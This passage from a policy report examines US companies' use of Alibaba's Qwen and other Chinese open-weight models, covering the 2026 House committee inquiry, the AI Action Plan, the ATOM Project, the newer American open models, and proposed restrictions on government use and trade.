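The risk for a company that uses Qwen is mainly political. The committees acknowledged in July that evidence of unauthorized distillation "would not, on its own, establish" that a model contains malicious code or any other defect. But the Treasury Secretary has raised the possibility of sanctions or trade restrictions on Chinese firms that distill American models on a large scale. In June the Department of War put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies. The listing does not stop private companies from using Qwen, but it makes further restrictions more plausible. Sanctions on payments would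 affect API customers first, since companies that host Qwen themselves, like Airbnb, pay Alibaba nothing. A ban on using the weights would affect both groups.

### What a user loses if releases stop

Decisions by Alibaba or Beijing could also interrupt the supply of Qwen models. In August 2026, TNW reported that Alibaba wanted to charge the heaviest users of its open models, and that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Licence terms have already begun to change. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, but Cornelißen notes that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has Alibaba's own licence.

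But Alibaba has a reason to keep releasing models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US commission on relations with China, argues that wide adoption brings improvements, which bring more adoption. Cutting off foreign developers would weaken that cycle. Beijing may still decide that the most advanced models are too valuable to share, though Alibaba could keep giving away the small ones that most people download.

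If access ended, an API customer would lose service that day, but a company that had downloaded the weights would keep a working model, and the Apache licence on Qwen3 is irrevocable. The company would miss out on better models, fixes for faults discovered later, and eventually the tools and advice that developers produce for a popular model family. Llama's 8B model has stayed popular long after Meta stopped updating it, which shows that this decline can be slow.

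A company that switches to another model has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months. These estimates come from a single company that was under investigation at the time, but they suggest that how hard a model is to replace depends more on how the company has built it into its systems than on where it came from.

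### The inquiry from July to November 2026

By the summer the committees had softened their tone. In a statement on 31 July, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they described "productive discussions" with Airbnb and Anysphere. In a letter to DoorDash the same day, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee granted much of what Chesky had argued. They recognized that Chinese open-weight models can offer good performance, lower costs, more customization and less reliance on a few American suppliers, and that running a model on infrastructure of one's own choosing may reduce some risks to data. They still asked how the developers had obtained the models' abilities, and how the models would behave when given sensitive code or tools.

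The two committees published different versions of one key sentence. In the letter, the chairmen called on the government to "scrutinize" American companies' reliance on Chinese models and to strengthen American alternatives. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), claims to quote the letter but has "reduce" in place of "scrutinize." In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts called the request politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

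The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a 50-page report on 20 November. They concluded that American companies use Chinese models widely but in ways that are hard to trace, and that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers want. They also described China's free releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 pages and found no allegation there that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had broken a law. The report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and out of the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three companies immediately responded to questions.

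The chairmen compared Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argued that models could be even harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products. Cursor's Composer 2 supports this point, since users could not tell at first that it came from Kimi. But replacing a model does not require removing physical equipment, and DoorDash expected to replace most of its own models very quickly. The comparison is stronger for products whose buyers don't know which model is inside than for a company like Airbnb, which knows that it runs Qwen and where.

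## What have Americans done in response?

American companies have released many more open-weight models since Qwen overtook Llama, encouraged by the White House and a campaign by researchers. None of the new entrants has come close to Qwen's downloads. Washington has done less to restrict Chinese models. The ban already in law applies to the government's own use, and private companies could still download and run Qwen in December 2026.

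### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, about five weeks before Qwen passed Llama in total downloads, so the plan was not a reaction to that event. In the section on open models, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House says that startups can adapt open models without depending on a single supplier, that organizations can keep sensitive data away from outside vendors, and that academics often need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. It also argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become worldwide standards in parts of business and research, and that the United States should therefore have leading ones.

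The plan leaves the decision to release a model to its developer and asks the government to create a supportive environment. It recommends five actions:

- Help a financial market for computing power to develop. Large cloud companies often require long contracts that startups and universities can't afford. A spot market would let them buy computing time for immediate use, and a forward market would let them fix a price for later.
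- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program that shares such resources.
- Build a lean, lasting organization to run NAIRR.
- Publish a new national plan for AI research and development.
- Bring interested parties together to promote the use of open models by small and medium-sized businesses.

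None of these actions funds the training of a leading open model. Cheaper computing power helps everyone who trains models, including companies that keep theirs closed. The plan therefore depended on American companies wanting to publish their best models, and a week later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

Some federal money followed. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, to build open models for science. The foundation also invited proposals that year for a permanent NAIRR operations center. The plan also required CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and it has since published several evaluations of Chinese models.

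Congress took up adoption by businesses a year later. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from using American open models and to work with American companies on those obstacles, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). The bill was introduced on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), and passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. The department would also publicize the risks of Chinese models, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported. Two weeks after the vote, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that developing more open models at home was key to countering China (Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The bill resembles the plan's fifth action and, like the plan, does more to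 promote the use of American models than to support their training.

### The ATOM Project

Lambert launched the ATOM Project on 4 August 2025, twelve days after the White House published its plan. In an essay in Interconnects, he praised the plan's tone but said the country still had a long way to go in "artifacts and actions". He thought NAIRR was useful for widening access but too diffuse to produce a breakthrough model. He wanted leading open models within six to twelve months.

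Lambert argued that AI research depends on models that researchers can take apart and modify, and that the country making those models benefits because new methods are developed around them. By August 2025, the ten highest-ranked open models on Arena were Chinese, as were the top three open models on Artificial Analysis's index. Lambert counted five strong open laboratories in China and one American competitor, Meta. He concluded that the United States needed at least one laboratory devoted to open models, with more than 10,000 leading graphics processors.

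The essay's main recommendation is for one such laboratory, but its body calls for several clusters of that size, so that the teams using them can learn from each other and no single failure ends the effort. The ATOM Project later changed the recommendation to "multiple labs". Lambert thinks a team needs at least 10,000 processors to run many experiments while it trains a large model. He warns against dividing the same hardware among many small projects, because none of them would have enough to build a leading model.

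The essay gives no budget, but if each processor rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 of them would cost about $175 million a year, excluding staff and data. That is more than the total of $152 million that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed to Ai2.

The campaign's supporters include Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Christopher Manning, investor Bill Gurley, and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Several others had a direct interest in the outcome. Ali Farhadi ran Ai2, where Lambert worked, and Oleksii Kuchaiev directed applied research at Nvidia, which makes open models and sells the processors the campaign wants purchased. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they make the list of names weaker evidence of independent agreement than it first appears.

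### How well the argument holds up

The claim about research applies to some kinds of research more than others. Scientists who want to alter a model's parameters or study its internal workings need the weights. Many others only need answers from a model, and OpenAI's mostly closed GPT models still led Qwen in Dunivin's count of papers. American scientists can also study Qwen. The better argument for a domestic model is that Alibaba doesn't publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can trace what a Qwen model learned back to that data. But that is an argument for models that are open-source in the strict sense, and a fairly small one can meet that need without beating the best Chinese models.

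Lambert's race metaphor exaggerated how alone Meta was, since Google, Microsoft and IBM were already releasing open-weight models. In November 2025 The ATOM Project added a list of American developers and acknowledged that the United States had about as many laboratories releasing good models as China, roughly 20. It now said the problem was instead that American models were often smaller and came with more restrictive licences. Some of the existing laboratories could therefore train larger models or simplify their licences, which might cost far less than founding new laboratories.

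The figure of 10,000 processors is also questionable. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048, and the American startup Arcee used the same number, of a newer type, for a 400B model released in January 2026. Lambert argues that the final training run is only part of the work, and he calls the famous $5 million figure for DeepSeek V3 misleading because it leaves out the other development costs. He is right that the figure is incomplete, and a laboratory that wants to stay in front must keep experimenting. Still, Arcee's model shows that a team can produce a very large open model with much less hardware than the campaign asked for.

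A very large model might not win back many users either, because Qwen's lead in downloads comes from its small models. Lambert does call for models of every size in his essay, down to ones that run on a phone. A strong large model can help train small ones through distillation, which is how Meta made its 30B Muse Glimmer. The case for a large cluster is therefore stronger than the download figures suggest, provided that small models follow the large one.

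There is also an economic objection. One critic called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced systems. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mixture of open and proprietary models. Nvidia can profit from giving models away because people who run them need processors. A company that depends on API fees has much less reason to do so, which is why the campaign looked to philanthropists and government as well as to business.

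### The risk of misuse

The essay says little about what criminals might do with a leading American open model. It mostly agrees with the White House that the benefits outweigh the risks measured so far. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, points out that nobody can take back published weights, even after users have removed the safeguards.

In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee. The developer said the model did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Over a few days in late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other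 financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attackers used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Supporters of American open models can reply that these capabilities are already public. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work might not slow China at all and would steer the world's developers toward Chinese models. But the reply that the danger already exists works only for American models no more capable than the ones anyone can download. The ATOM Project wants open models that are "the best models in the world", so its supporters could rely on that reply less as the project succeeded.

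Some writers accept open release but want conditions on it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, says that governments are promoting openness while leaving its risks largely unaddressed. It proposes technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but sees no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce foreseeable risks. Both positions are compatible with training more American models, but they would make the training slower or more expensive, and some models might not meet the conditions.

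### The new American models

In August 2025, the day after Lambert's essay appeared, OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 license in two sizes, about 120B and 20B parameters. These were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI stored most of the parameters in roughly four bits each, so the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. It became the most downloaded model in its size class.

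Ai2 followed in November with Olmo 3, released in 7B and 32B sizes under Apache 2.0. It is one of the few models that are open source in the strict sense, and The ATOM Project called the 32B version the best fully open language model to date. Nvidia began releasing its Nemotron 3 family in December with a 30B model and added the 120B Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026. Nvidia releases them under its own licence, which permits commercial use, and has published much of the training data. For a model of its size, Nemotron 3 Super started nearly as well as gpt-oss-120b.

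Arcee's 400B model, Trinity Large, also carries the Apache licence. Thinking Machines Lab, which had been offering Qwen to its customers, released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026. Reflection, a startup that had funding but no model when The ATOM Project drew up its list, released Beam in October. With these releases and Meta's return to open weights that August, American developers had more domestic open-weight models to choose from than at any time since Llama's decline began.

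Little of this is clearly a result of the campaign. gpt-oss came out the day after the campaign's essay, too soon to have been a response to it. Nvidia and Ai2 were already making open models, and their staff supported the campaign because they agreed with it. Lambert may have helped later entrants find money or attention, but the timing of their releases doesn't show that he did.

The new models have had a modest effect on total downloads. By March 2026, Lambert and Brand counted about 56 million downloads for Nvidia, Ai2 and the other newer American developers, excluding OpenAI. Qwen had 942 million, and at its February rate it gained 56 million in less than eleven days. Automatic downloads inflate Qwen's total, so the real difference in use is probably smaller. Inkling, Beam and Meta's new models came out after that count.

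The two House committees attribute part of the price difference to Chinese developers' willingness to run heavy losses, with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. Lambert had suggested a year earlier that this resembled selling subsidized exports below cost. Subsidies matter most where customers pay by the token for a large hosted model. They explain less about the small models behind Qwen's downloads, since a company that hosts an 8B model itself pays the developer nothing, whether the model is Chinese or American.

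### Limits on government use

Congress has so far focused mainly on which AI the government itself may use. In June 2025 members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using foreign adversaries' AI and require a public list of such models, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). A narrower rule became law in the defense act for fiscal 2026. According to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, it prohibits AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, and has further provisions on companies that appear on certain government lists or are subject to foreign influence. The section doesn't name Alibaba, but officials will probably treat Qwen the same way because Alibaba is on the Department of War's list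 of Chinese military companies.

These rules don't apply to a private company such as Airbnb, which can go on using Qwen for its customers. A ban on AI "developed by" DeepSeek clearly covers DeepSeek's own models. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that an American firm fine-tunes from one of them, renames and sells to an agency, because the firm developed the product but DeepSeek did most of the training. A public list of forbidden models would also miss some derivatives, because developers upload new ones every day. An effective rule would have to cover the models that a product was derived from, and suppliers would have to keep records of them.

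Congress's next opportunity to restrict Chinese AI is the defense bill for fiscal 2027. LawAI notes that the drafts contain provisions on AI procurement. The main proposal in them for restricting Chinese AI is section 1651 of the U.S. Senate's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the Senate Armed Services Committee reported to the full Senate on 15 June. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its own version by mid-October, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. The chambers have to agree on one text before any of it takes effect. A separate House proposal, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), is at an earlier stage.

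### Disclosure and trade restrictions

The administration has considered making private companies disclose their use of Chinese models instead of banning it. The Treasury and the White House science office discussed a rule that would require companies like Airbnb to do so on their websites. Three people described the plan to Reuters, whose story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) says that it aims to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear in mid-November whether the idea had much support. The rule would leave Qwen legal but would face the same question about derivatives, because a company that buys a renamed model, as Cursor's customers did, may not know what it should disclose.

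Harsher measures have met organized resistance. Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions, and Lawfare mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such liability would affect far more people than a procurement ban, since most developers get Qwen from a site or cloud service run by an American company. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

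The administration has also held back proposals to add more Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which American companies can't export certain goods, software or technology without a licence. A listing restricts what the foreign company can obtain from America, but it doesn't forbid Americans to download the models that company gives away, or cover derivatives made by others. Being on the list also didn't stop Zhipu from releasing the model that, according to the House committees, NIST called the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations.

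Export controls work best on things that someone can still withhold. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026). Alibaba could not do the same with Qwen3, because thousands of people and companies hold copies of the weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam argues that controls can still help if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. For Qwen, the candidates are the processors Alibaba needs to train its next models and the access to American models that it allegedly uses for distillation, though neither control would affect models people have already downloaded.

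Controls on American open models would create a different problem. Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and that the checks would do little about misuse inside the United States. The controls would also make American models harder to get without restricting Qwen.
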